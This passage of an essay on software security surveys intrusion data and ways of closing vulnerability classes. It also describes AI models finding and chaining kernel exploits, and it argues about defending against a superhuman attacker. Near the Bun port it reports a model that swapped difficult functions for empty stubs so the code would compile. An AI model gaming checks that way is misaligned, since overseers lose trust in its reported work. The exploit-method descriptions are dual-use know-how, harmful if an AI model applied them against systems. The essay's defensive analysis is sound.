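3. Log4j asks the attacker's server for the object.
4. The server replies with the location of a Java class, which is a piece of program code.
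5. Java downloads the class and runs it with the website's privileges.

Newer versions of Java blocked the download in step 5 by default. Attackers could often get around this by making Java assemble something harmful from classes already in the application.

No step reads or writes memory out of bounds. Each part of the library works as designed, although its developers didn't mean for strangers to use it.

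Like a parameterised query, the logging call takes a template and a separate value, but Log4j joined the two before it searched for lookups. The visitor's text could therefore add an instruction, as it can in SQL injection. The maintainers' first fix restricted the feature. Within days they had to publish a second, which closed the route by construction because it stopped Log4j from interpreting lookups in messages at all.

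Log4Shell is good evidence that attackers can still run their own code in memory-safe programs. It is much weaker evidence that closing one class of vulnerability pushes attackers to another, because nobody has shown that attackers turned to Log4j after failing to find memory errors.

### The xz backdoor: an attacker with commit rights

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. For years one volunteer did most of the maintenance. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent in useful changes, and other accounts, quite possibly run by the same people, pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor.

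The malicious code was hidden in files that looked like test data. A script that was in the release archive but not the public source repository inserted the code into the compression library during the build. On some distributions, the SSH server, which administrators use to log in remotely, loads that library indirectly. The backdoor then replaced a function that the server uses to check logins, so anyone with a particular secret key could run commands without logging in.

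Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to the library and published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release. The stable versions of the major distributions hadn't yet adopted that release.

Writing the library in Rust would not have helped, because the attacker wrote the code and controlled the build. For the same reason, Kern says the guarantees of Safe Coding do not cover malicious developers. A check that compares the finished binary with its source, like the one for seL4, could have exposed the extra code. Isolation could have limited the damage, since a compression library does not need access to login checks. But researchers have broken out of library compartments on CheriBSD from the same starting point, a malicious library inside a benign program.

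The operation took more than two years and, as far as anyone knows, gained nothing. But it nearly gave the attackers access to an enormous number of servers, and a slightly faster backdoor might have escaped notice. One failure also can't show how often similar attempts succeed.

Attackers can also get into a company by being hired, which gives them access without a software flaw. Insiders accounted for 6% of the intrusions in *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers who had obtained their jobs under false or stolen identities. Half of these cases went undetected for at least 122 days.

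### How intrusions began in 2025

Mandiant identified an exploit as the way in more often than anything else for the sixth year running. The pattern is very different in cloud services, for which SecurityWeek reports the firm's figures:

| Way in | All investigations | Cloud intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 32% | 6% |
| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 16% |
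| Email phishing | 6% | 15% |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% |
| Compromise of a third party | 5% | 17% |

The first column covers only cases where investigators could identify the route. A company that keeps its data in somebody else's cloud application would gain little from closing more vulnerability classes in its own software.

Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, and voice phishing rose to second place. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), explains that attackers moved to the telephone as automated controls on email improved. This is probably the clearest displacement in the recent data. The move also made the attack more work, because a caller has to talk to each victim, while one email can go to thousands of people. The work may decrease again, as attackers already use language models to personalise their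 approaches and build rapport.

Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found a similar share for exploits, which began 31% of breaches in the 2026 edition, up from 20%, and overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Security Point Break (2026) notes that credential abuse fell to 13% partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to obtain information or access. Mandiant also changed its categories for social engineering, so neither firm's figures can be compared cleanly between years.

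Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the incidents behind the rise in exploitation, from November 2024 to October 2025, predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Verizon blames the rise on slow repair. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. Faster patching would help only so far, because Kutscher puts the first exploitation, on average, about seven days before the patch. A defence that removes the flaw before release does not depend on how quickly a patch arrives.

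Misconfigurations last even longer. Organisations took nearly eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions that Verizon found. Only 23% of outside suppliers completely fixed the gaps in multi-factor login on their cloud accounts, according to Help Net Security. This also matters to their customers, because third parties had a part in 48% of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026).

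None of these sources estimates the total number of break-ins. Verizon studied more than 22,000 breaches, but that figure depends on which organisations contribute data, so it can't be used to calculate D.

### Which flaws attackers exploited

CISA added 245 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 185 in 2024, according to Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026). Of the 2025 additions, 94 dated from earlier years, about 24 more than in 2024. The other 151 were new, up from roughly 115. The catalogue doesn't count victims, so a flaw that attackers used once adds as much to the total as one they used on 10,000 servers.

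MITRE lists the number of catalogue entries beside each weakness in the 2025 Top 25. Grouped by type, they come to:

| Type of weakness | Exploited entries | Known way to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection of SQL, scripts, commands or code | 40 | keep data apart from code |
| Memory safety | 39 | memory-safe languages, largely also CHERI |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 11 | formats that can carry only data |
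| Path traversal | 10 | capabilities to folders |
| Missing or incorrect access control | 16 | partial: refuse unless the caller presents a right |
| Other | 7 | no general method |

The first four rows make up 100 of the 123 entries, or 81%. Most of the exploited flaws therefore belong to classes that people already know how to close, at least in new software. Code injection, with seven entries, is the most doubtful of these classes, because some products are designed to run their users' code.

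This probably understates logic flaws. Authentication bypass by an alternate path ranked eighth among exploited weaknesses but didn't make the Top 25. The counts also depend on how each flaw is labelled. One of the three flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025 let people upload files to SAP NetWeaver, a business platform, without logging in. Mandiant calls it improper authorization, while Cyble lists it as unrestricted file upload. Both labels are reasonable, but it would count as an access-control flaw only under Mandiant's.

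That is a reason for caution about the zero that MITRE lists for missing authorization. The weakness rose from 25th in the Top 25 of 2020 to 18th, 16th, 11th, 9th and then 4th in 2025. Displacement may explain part of the rise, but a weakness can also rise because others fall, and MITRE changed its method in both 2024 and 2025. Absolute numbers also grew for nearly every class. In the 2025 data, MITRE counted over 3,000 more records for cross-site scripting and almost 1,000 more for SQL injection, though both classes already had good defences.

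Google's data on zero-days support the idea that attackers often move to places where nobody has closed the class. Browsers accounted for under 10% of the 90 zero-days in 2025, far less than in 2021 and 2022, while the number in operating systems rose from 31 to 39 in a year. Charrier and colleagues examined that year's escapes from browser sandboxes, the barriers that confine a web page's code. All of them went through the operating system or device-specific components such as graphics drivers, rather than a general flaw in the sandbox, and several still used memory errors. Google's analysts warn that attackers have become better at hiding, so the fall in browser attacks could be smaller than it looks.

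Enterprise products had a record 43 zero-days, or 48% of the year's total. Zero-days in consumer products also rose, from 42 to 47. Of the enterprise zero-days, 21 were in security and networking equipment, where command and SQL injection were common. Memory errors made up about 35% of all the year's zero-days.

### Substitute routes that designers can close

**Phishing.** A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. At registration, the user's device creates the pair for that site's domain, gives the site the public key and keeps the private one. A login then works as follows:

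1. The site sends a random number, the challenge.
2. The browser adds the origin, which is the address of the site that asked.
3. The device signs both with the private key for that domain.
4. The site uses the public key to check the signature, and also checks the challenge and the origin.

signature = sign(private key, challenge, origin)

A fake site can copy the real one, but its address is different, so the browser won't use the real site's passkey there. Users can't read the private key out to a caller because they never see it. A one-time code doesn't protect users in this way, because the victim can type it into the fake page and the attacker can enter it on the real one seconds later.

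Property P is that no signature made for another site can log anyone in to this one. It assumes an honest browser, a device that keeps the key secret, and an attacker who can't run scripts on the genuine site. Attackers in Mandiant's cases often did not need to break a property like P. One group telephoned help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and login settings. Another persuaded staff to authorise a malicious copy of a business application, which works even when the login is genuine. Kutscher describes thefts of session cookies and access tokens, which prove to a service that the user has already logged in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that attackers used misconfigurations to create administrator accounts that bypass multi-factor login.

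Some of these gaps can be fixed technically, for example by tying a session to one device. Account recovery is harder to fix because people lose their phones, and somebody has to decide whether a caller who claims to have lost one is telling the truth.

**Path traversal.** A program that serves photos might open a file like this:

```python
open("/srv/photos/" + name)
```

If a visitor asks for `../../etc/passwd`, each pair of dots moves up one folder, and the program opens a system file. Capsicum, a feature of FreeBSD, prevents this with capabilities. The program opens the photos folder, then enters a mode in which it can name files only relative to a folder it already has open, and the kernel refuses any path that leads outside that folder. The developers of CHERIoT call this flaw, known as path traversal, a solved problem in capability systems and see no excuse for new interfaces that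 allow it. Yet it was behind 13 of the vulnerabilities that CISA added to its catalogue in 2025.

The guarantee covers the folder's boundary. If two customers' private photos are in the same folder, the program can still send one customer's photo to the other.

**Unsafe deserialisation.** Programs often turn an object into bytes to send it somewhere, then rebuild it later. In Java's built-in format, the bytes specify which classes to create, so an attacker who can change them may be able to run code. Charrier and colleagues describe such a flaw in a SonicWall remote-access appliance, which sent objects to visitors' browsers and accepted them back without checking for changes. SonicWall fixed this by encrypting the objects with a random key. This is a mitigation, because it fails if another flaw leaks the key. Switching to a format that can express only numbers, text and lists would have closed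 the route, but would have required rewriting more of the product.

In most software, if the programmer forgets to check whether a caller may perform an action, the action succeeds. CHERIoT reverses this by requiring a capability for each sensitive operation, so the same mistake blocks a legitimate user, who reports a bug, instead of letting an attacker in.

But the programmer can choose the wrong access right. Suppose a shop's web server holds a capability to every order and uses it whenever a visitor asks for an order by number. The database receives a valid right each time, so any visitor can read anyone's order. To prevent this, the server has to use a right that covers only the visitor's own orders, and somebody has to write the code that decides which orders those are.

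### Why logic flaws resist closure

Memory safety has the same definition in every program, so a compiler can forbid access outside an object without knowing what the program is for. A logic flaw is a departure from what the program's owner intended, and that intention differs from one program to the next.

Take a shop that gives refunds. A customer paid p for an order, and the refunds so far are r₁ to rₙ. The programmer checks that each refund is no larger than the payment:

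rᵢ ≤ p for every i

The owner wanted the total to stay within the payment:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ p

If a shop's code checks only that each refund is no larger than the purchase price, a customer who paid 100 can ask for two refunds of 60. Each passes the check, and the shop loses 20. A proof that the code enforces this rule would still succeed, much as a proof about seL4 can succeed when the specification is wrong. The shop also needs a rule that total refunds can't exceed the purchase price, which is easy to enforce once somebody writes it down. No language designer could have written that rule in advance, because another business might deliberately refund more than the purchase price as compensation.

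Owners often don't know their full policy until an odd case comes up. A hospital may let doctors read only their own patients' records, and then an unconscious patient arrives at night. If the rule has no exception, the patient may die. If the rule lets any doctor claim an emergency, an attacker with a doctor's account can use the same exception.

Logic flaws are also hard to detect automatically. An out-of-bounds write often crashes the program under test, which alerts the tester, but a server that sends a customer someone else's invoice returns an ordinary page. Similarly, Charrier and colleagues write that vendors struggle to find design flaws in enterprise appliances because the software is "behaving as designed".

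Designers can still close some narrower groups of vulnerabilities. A database can attach a customer's identity to every row and filter each query by it, so that a forgotten check can't expose another customer's data. This works because thousands of applications share the policy that customers see only their own rows, but it doesn't help with a rule that only one business has.

### Moved, or made more expensive?

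This evidence may mean that closing a class just moves attacks elsewhere. Google's yearly count of zero-days has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, despite years of work on browsers and phones. When email filters improved, attackers switched to phone calls. High costs may not deter attackers for long either, because surveillance companies develop exploits and spread the expense over many customers. In 2025, Google for the first time attributed more zero-days to these companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

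The opposing view is that attackers now work harder for less access. They need longer exploit chains to control a phone, and some accept less than full control. In an attack on Samsung phones that Google's analysts describe, a single malicious image exploited a memory flaw in a service that scans pictures. It gave the attackers the phone's photos and videos but not control of the whole device, though that may be enough for a spy. The attackers could also choose where in memory to write, and the Scudo allocator, which had neutralised the linear overflow in Android's Rust code, did not stop them.

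Both readings fit a simple model. Suppose an attacker can reach a target by n routes with costs c₁ to cₙ, and success is worth V. The attack pays if

V > min(c₁, …, cₙ)

If attackers have three routes that cost $5,000, $20,000 and $100,000, closing the cheapest protects every target worth between $5,000 and $20,000 to them. Attackers who want something more valuable switch to the second route and pay four times as much. Closing the most expensive route protects nobody while the other two stay open. An owner who sees no benefit from closing a class may have closed one that attackers weren't relying on.

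The model leaves out scale. A flaw in a popular product may cost $100,000 to find and then let an attacker into 10,000 companies for $10 each, whereas each phone call takes about as long as the last. If attackers had to switch from such flaws to phone calls, there would be far fewer victims, even if attackers could still reach the most valuable ones. In 2025 many attackers didn't need to switch, because they could still use command injection against network security appliances.

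## What AI systems have done against these defences, and for them

Every route into a system takes attackers less work if software can do the searching. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that can find vulnerabilities and write exploits with little human help. The company gave access only to selected partners and open-source developers, and published an account of tests of the model against several of the defences covered so far. AI systems have also helped defenders, for instance by moving a large program to Rust in 11 days.

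### How Anthropic ran the tests

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a fairly simple procedure:

1. The testers put a program and its source code in a container with no connection to the internet.
2. The model rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Many copies of the model start work, each on a different file, beginning with the highest rated. The prompt asks for little more than a vulnerability in the program. Each copy reads the code, runs it and tests its own suspicions.
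4. Another copy discards reports that are correct but trivial.
5. Hired security professionals check the most severe findings before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers.

The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic hashes of some reports, which can later prove that it had those reports in April but not that they were correct.

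The choice of targets also limits what the results show. The team concentrated on memory errors in C and C++, partly because automatic tools confirm these errors almost perfectly. Most of the tests therefore measured how well the model attacks code that isn't built to rule them out.

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Both models attacked a test program without the browser's sandbox, so none of these exploits was a complete break-in.

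### Mitigations in FreeBSD and Linux

CVE-2026-4747 is a 17-year-old stack overflow in FreeBSD's server for NFS, a protocol for sharing files over a network. It let a stranger on the internet take full control of the machine. Mythos Preview found the flaw after several hours of scanning and wrote a working exploit, with no human help after the first request. An independent security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

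Two common mitigations were missing. Stack canaries were available, but the FreeBSD kernel's compiler setting adds them only to functions that contain character arrays, and the buffer that overflowed was an array of integers. Carlini and colleagues admit that from reading the source they might have expected a canary to stop the attack. FreeBSD also loads its kernel at the same address every time. On CheriBSD, which contains the same code, the processor stopped the overflow itself.

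Linux uses more mitigations, and they did better. Mythos Preview found a number of memory errors in the kernel, many of which an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a remote break-in. In October, however, Anthropic said it had exploited the TCP flaw described earlier. That flaw may have been easier to exploit than the ones from April, but the April result is still not reliable evidence of a lasting limit.

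Mythos Preview had more success when it started with an ordinary user's access to a Linux machine and tried to gain administrator rights. A single flaw often gives an attacker only one forbidden ability, such as reading kernel memory or writing to it. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two to four flaws into a complete exploit.

In a separate test, the team gave the model 100 known kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The two exploits that Anthropic published need a network-administration permission that isn't granted on most hardened machines. Training data may also have helped, since in a few cases the model referred to published guides to the same flaws.

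### The flaw in a memory-safe monitor

A virtual machine monitor runs a cloud customer's virtual machine and isolates it from the host and from other customers. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw let a malicious customer write outside a buffer in the monitor's memory. The faulty write was in unsafe code, which a monitor can't avoid because it has to deal with hardware and raw memory.

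The model could crash the monitor but failed to write an exploit that took control of the host. This is a better result for the defender than the one for FreeBSD, though it is only one case. Anthropic also thinks the flaw could be part of a longer exploit chain.

Anthropic did not name the monitor, but the best candidate is Firecracker, an open-source monitor written in Rust. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in Firecracker that lets a customer crash the monitor and possibly run code on the host. AWS published the notice on the same day as Anthropic's report and thanked Anthropic for finding the flaw. But Anthropic called its flaw unpatched, while AWS already had a fix, and neither company links the two in its account. Once the document matching Anthropic's published hash for the monitor is public, readers will be able to check whether the flaws are the same.

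If it is the same flaw, its reach was limited to users who turned on an optional way of connecting virtual devices. The attacker needs administrator rights inside the virtual machine, and running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom kernel. AWS says none of its own services were affected.

Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* draws a harsher conclusion. It argues that increasingly capable models will keep exploring the code Firecracker uses to imitate hardware devices, however many flaws its developers patch. Edera has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a competing product without that code. The argument is still sound as far as it goes, since removing the code also removes any flaws that patching would miss, but a buyer would also need to know what Edera's product relies on instead.

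### Logic flaws become easier to find

Automatic tools rarely catch logic flaws. Human testers recognise that a login function is flawed if it lets in the wrong person, because they know what it is for. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can reliably make the same judgement.

The model found weaknesses in how widely used cryptography libraries implement protocols such as TLS and SSH. Some would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private traffic. One critical flaw allowed an attacker to bypass certificate authentication. The model also found many logic flaws in web applications, which Anthropic could not describe because nobody had fixed them yet.

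No tool can confirm these findings automatically either, so some of the reports could be wrong, and Anthropic gives no error rate for them.

If the ability is real, though, it matters more for closed classes than the FreeBSD exploit does. A shop that moves to Rust and binds all its queries can still have a faulty refund rule. Until now, such flaws have been partly protected because finding them required someone to learn what each business intended. A model that infers this from the code removes part of that work.

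### Does the line between tedium and hard barriers hold?

Anthropic concludes from its tests that some mitigations work mainly by making exploitation tedious, and that these may become much weaker because a model can repeat tedious steps at scale. It expects "hard barriers" to remain useful, including randomising the kernel's address and W^X, a rule that no piece of memory may be both writable and executable.

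Anthropic's choice of address randomisation is odd, since Mythos Preview got past it. In several exploits, the model used one flaw to learn where the kernel was and another to change it. It also found a place where Linux deliberately reveals a kernel address to ordinary programs. Anthropic presumably means that patience alone won't defeat randomisation, because an attacker has to find a second flaw. That is a real obstacle, but a model that finds flaws quickly can find the second one too.

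W^X held in the FreeBSD case only in the sense that the attacker's data never ran as code. The exploit still gained full control by reusing instructions already in the kernel. The rule's property P did not cover what the owner cared about.

A more useful line runs between defences that an extra flaw can defeat and defences that leave no flaw of that kind to find. Suppose a system contains n flaws that would each give the attacker the missing step, and the attacker has an independent chance p of finding and using each one. The chance of getting past the defence is

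1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an invented example with 50 such flaws, an attacker with p = 1% succeeds about 39% of the time. If a better model raises p to 10%, the attacker succeeds 99.5% of the time. If a class is closed, n is zero within the guarantee's scope, so the attacker's chance of success there is zero whatever p is. The monitor's flaw doesn't contradict this, because Rust's guarantee doesn't cover unsafe code.

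### Memory tagging on Apple's M5

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) falls between these two kinds. It builds on memory tagging, a feature of Arm processors. The hardware keeps a four-bit tag for each 16 bytes of memory, every pointer carries its own tag, and the processor can stop an access if the two tags differ. Four bits allow only 16 values, so if the tags were purely random, a stray pointer would match about once in 16 attempts. Apple adds further protections in the allocator and the kernel. MIE is still a mitigation, though an exceptionally strong one.

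Calif, a security company, used Mythos Preview to attack a Mac with an M5 chip and kernel MIE turned on. A Calif researcher found the flaws on 25 April 2026, and by 1 May the team had an exploit that took an ordinary user to full administrator rights. Calif believes it was the first public exploit of its kind on MIE hardware. The model helped find the flaws, which belonged to familiar classes, and helped with the rest of the work. Calif says getting past a new mitigation still needed human experts.

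Apple fixed the flaws in macOS 26.6, and Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* then disclosed their classes. One was a type confusion, in which code treats one kind of object as another. The other exposed leftover kernel data because the kernel returned a block of memory it had never filled.

The second flaw shows a limit of any scheme that checks where a pointer leads. The kernel read its own block through a valid pointer, so the tags matched and the hardware had nothing to detect. CHERI's bounds would not have stopped that read either, whereas safe Rust doesn't let a program read memory it hasn't initialised. CHERI should do better against type confusions that make a program use an ordinary number as a pointer, since such a number has no capability tag.

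Calif invited others to build an exploit from the same two flaws. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an attempt by an AI agent running on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. After five days, with occasional comments from Suiche, the agent could write to kernel memory but had not gained administrator rights.

The agent couldn't take two obvious routes because Apple keeps user credentials in memory that even the kernel's ordinary code can't change, and signs important pointers. It then got stuck on a step that depended on what happened to be in memory after each restart.

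This is weak evidence about memory tagging, because the target was a virtual machine and the account doesn't list tagging among the four active defences. The agent also wrote the account. But it shows that a freely available model can now do a good part of the work that recently needed specialists.

There is less evidence on seL4 and CHERI. The seL4 release that fixed issues Anthropic had reported followed an audit of code that had no proofs, and a human researcher wrote the program for the CheriBSD test. Neither case shows what a strong model would achieve if it spent weeks attacking seL4's verified code or looking for an overly broad capability on a CHERI system. The library escapes on CheriBSD suggest that looking for such a capability would be more promising.

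### How much credit does the model deserve?

Some critics doubt that Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Anthropic implied. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE isolated the code relevant to the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models with public weights, which recovered much of the same analysis. AISLE runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits if buyers believe that the surrounding system matters more than the model.

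Its test also leaves out a large part of the task, because somebody had already chosen the code to examine. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* repeated the exercise on CVE-2026-4747 with whole files. Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after giving a wrong answer. GPT 5.4 found it in two of eight, and the best open model found it once. When Semgrep supplied just the function, all three commercial models it tested recognised the flaw.

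Anthropic's most serious finding in OpenBSD, a 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash the machine, came from a run that cost under $50. But nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed, so Anthropic had to pay for a wider search. The thousand runs together cost almost $20,000 and also turned up several dozen other findings.

Mythos Preview's lead was short. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, reported in May that GPT-5.5, which was already on general release, had matched it in a British government evaluation. Which company was first matters little when judging a defence, because an ordinary attacker may now have a tool that finds old flaws in well-tested code for the price of a used car.

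### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Cost has also been the main argument against rewriting old software in safe languages. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written 535,496 lines of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, as in C. They fuzzed Bun continuously and ran a memory-error detector on every change, but they still kept finding use-after-free errors, double frees and leaks to fix.

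Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, recounts how he moved the whole of that code to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, so he is hardly a neutral witness. He does give a lot of detail, including the failures:

1. He spent about three hours with the model writing a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. The model then worked out how long each stored pointer had to stay valid.
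2. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. Up to 64 copies of the model translated the files in parallel, keeping the structure of the original. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and another applied their corrections.
4. The result didn't compile. The copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, by Sumner's count. (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives about 1,600.)
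5. They then repaired the program until it passed Bun's existing tests on every platform.

The work before the merge would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and says Bun would never have spent that much time on it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the released program.

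### What checked the port, and what got through

Nobody can carefully read a million new lines in 11 days. Sumner read parts of the code himself and otherwise relied on several kinds of check, each with its own gap:

| Check | What it covers | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | memory safety in safe code | errors in unsafe code and in C or C++ libraries |
| Bun's own tests | behaviour in some 60,000 tests on Linux | behaviour that nobody tests |
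| AI reviewers | each change, read with suspicion | mistakes that the model tends to repeat |
| Fuzzing after the merge | parsers, run 100 billion times | the rest of the program |

The tests were unusually good for this purpose because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any.

The reviewers caught errors that the compiler allowed. In one, the Rust code passed a block of memory to a C library and then freed it while the library was still using it. That would have caused a use-after-free followed by a double free, both of which the port was meant to prevent.

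If two reviewers each miss a given flaw 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time. If they are copies of one model and share a blind spot, both could miss it close to 10% of the time. The 19 regressions that Sumner reports, all since fixed, may reflect a shared blind spot of this kind. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. For example, Zig runs a function inside an assertion in every build, but Rust's debug assertion removes it from the released program, which silently lost a necessary step as a result.

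The model also took shortcuts, replacing difficult functions with empty ones when Sumner asked for code that compiled. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

In another regression, the port copied an old indexing mistake from the Zig code and made it reachable by shrinking a table. Rust stopped the program before it could write past the end of the table. Zig's bounds checks could have done the same, but Bun's developers had turned them off on macOS and Linux and left them on only for Windows. Part of the gain from moving to Rust therefore came from enforcing a check that Zig already offered.

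It is not yet clear how safe the new Bun is. About 4% of its Rust code, roughly 27,000 lines, is unsafe. Those lines would contain about 27 flaws at the density Google gives for C and C++, but an expected 0.14 at the density of Android's unsafe Rust, which is one flaw in 200,000 lines. A hurried line-by-line translation probably has more flaws per line than Android's reviewed code, but the range is too wide to say much more.

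Sumner counts 128 old bugs that no longer occur, though they range from crashes to miscoloured help text. About a fifth of Bun was C++ before the port. Bun also contains large C and C++ libraries, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser, which the port did not replace.

### Proofs that an AI system writes

An owner has better grounds to trust an AI-written proof than an AI-written port. Bun's tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, whereas a proof assistant such as Isabelle checks every step of a proof. It therefore doesn't matter whether an expert, a student or an unreliable model wrote the proof, or how many attempts failed first, as long as the checker accepts only correct proofs.

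Language models can already write machine-checked proofs for small programs. But if proof effort grows with the square of code size, as in the law Heiser cites, a kernel the size of Linux would still take about 240,000 person-years to prove even if an AI system cut the effort a thousandfold. At seL4's rate, a 500-line component would take about eight months of work, and a tenfold reduction would bring that to less than one month. Reducing proof effort therefore favours systems built from small, isolated parts. It could also help to repair existing proofs after an urgent fix.

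The checker doesn't test whether the theorem is the right one. Suppose a team wants a function that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is short. The team must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A model under pressure to finish may find such gaps more often than an expert who knows what the function is for. The model in the Bun port did something similar when it was asked for code that compiled and supplied empty functions.

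A team should also forbid the model from changing the specification or adding unproved assumptions, and search the proof for markers of unfinished steps, such as Isabelle's "sorry". These checks are easy to automate, but reading the specification is not. If AI systems start to write specifications as well as proofs, people will have far more specifications to read.

### Is cost still the main obstacle?

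Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig. At that price, translating 40 million lines, roughly the size of Linux, would cost about $12 million, which is small compared with what companies spend on Linux each year. This weakens the case for leaving old C alone until somebody has a reason to rewrite it.

Linux would probably cost more to translate than the price for Bun suggests. A kernel needs more unsafe code than Bun does, much of it runs only on particular hardware, and no single test suite covers its behaviour as well as Bun's does for Bun. C code also lacks some of the information about memory ownership that Rust requires. DARPA's TRACTOR programme, announced in 2024, funds research into this problem. It aims to produce the kind of Rust a skilled programmer would write, while Sumner settled for a close copy of the old code and left improvements for later. The Linux maintainers would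 also have to accept and maintain 40 million unfamiliar lines.

Making code easier to translate does little for programs whose source code is lost, or for devices that never receive updates. It also doesn't ensure that vendors will act. SQL injection persisted for two decades after its remedy became available, even though the remedy takes almost no extra work in new code.

The number of flaws AI is discovering may change vendors' minds about porting. When Anthropic published its April report, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Part of that delay came from checking the reports by hand before sending them. But if models keep finding flaws faster than people can fix them, a vendor with a large C program may find it cheaper to port the program than to keep up with the patches.

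## Whether a superhuman attacker could go around these defences

In 2026 AI systems found flaws faster than people could fix them. Nobody has yet seen what an attacker far more capable than any human would do to a system with few flaws left, so any answer has to rest on argument and past failures. People disagree about whether defenders can close a system's attack space, meaning everything an attacker could try against it, or whether a clever enough attacker will always find something the defenders left out.

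### The argument from proof

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, are confident that defenders can stop a superhuman attacker. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that powerful computers should run only software that carries a machine-checked proof of its safety. AI systems could write the software and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an attacker of any intelligence "can't do what's provably impossible".

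Tegmark and Omohundro claim that if no proof of a system's safety exists, the system must have a vulnerability. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so either a complete description of it is enough to prove it safe, or some sequence of inputs makes it unsafe. They think a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that sequence.

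But a hole can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose a device opens for whoever sends the right 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so no proof can rule out a lucky guess. An attacker who tries a trillion keys a second would need around 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average. Intelligence helps only if there is a shortcut, such as a badly chosen key. The useful guarantee is that, without a shortcut, the chance of success after q guesses is at most q/2¹²⁸.

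In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a larger group (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) later broadened the proposal to include guarantees of this kind. They ask for a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model.

A small system also favours the defender, because an attacker's skill at searching helps little against it. For example, a valve controller might accept a two-byte message, act on it and forget it. There are only 65,536 possible messages, and an engineer can try them all in under a second. If the controller remembers earlier messages, there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible sequences of ten, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, so the engineer needs a proof instead of a test. The proof still has very little code to cover.

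### Closing by property and closing by list

Much of the force of this case comes from the difference between closing by property and closing by list. Call the set of inputs that would harm a system Bad. A defender who works from a list blocks a set L, and the system is safe only if

Bad ⊆ L

A defender who works from a property accepts only a set G, and the system is safe if

G ∩ Bad = ∅

A defender has to think of every harmful input to get L right, but only has to understand the inputs they let in to get G right. If a shop offers its visitors two sort orders, G has two members, and the programmers don't need to know how many ways there are to inject SQL.

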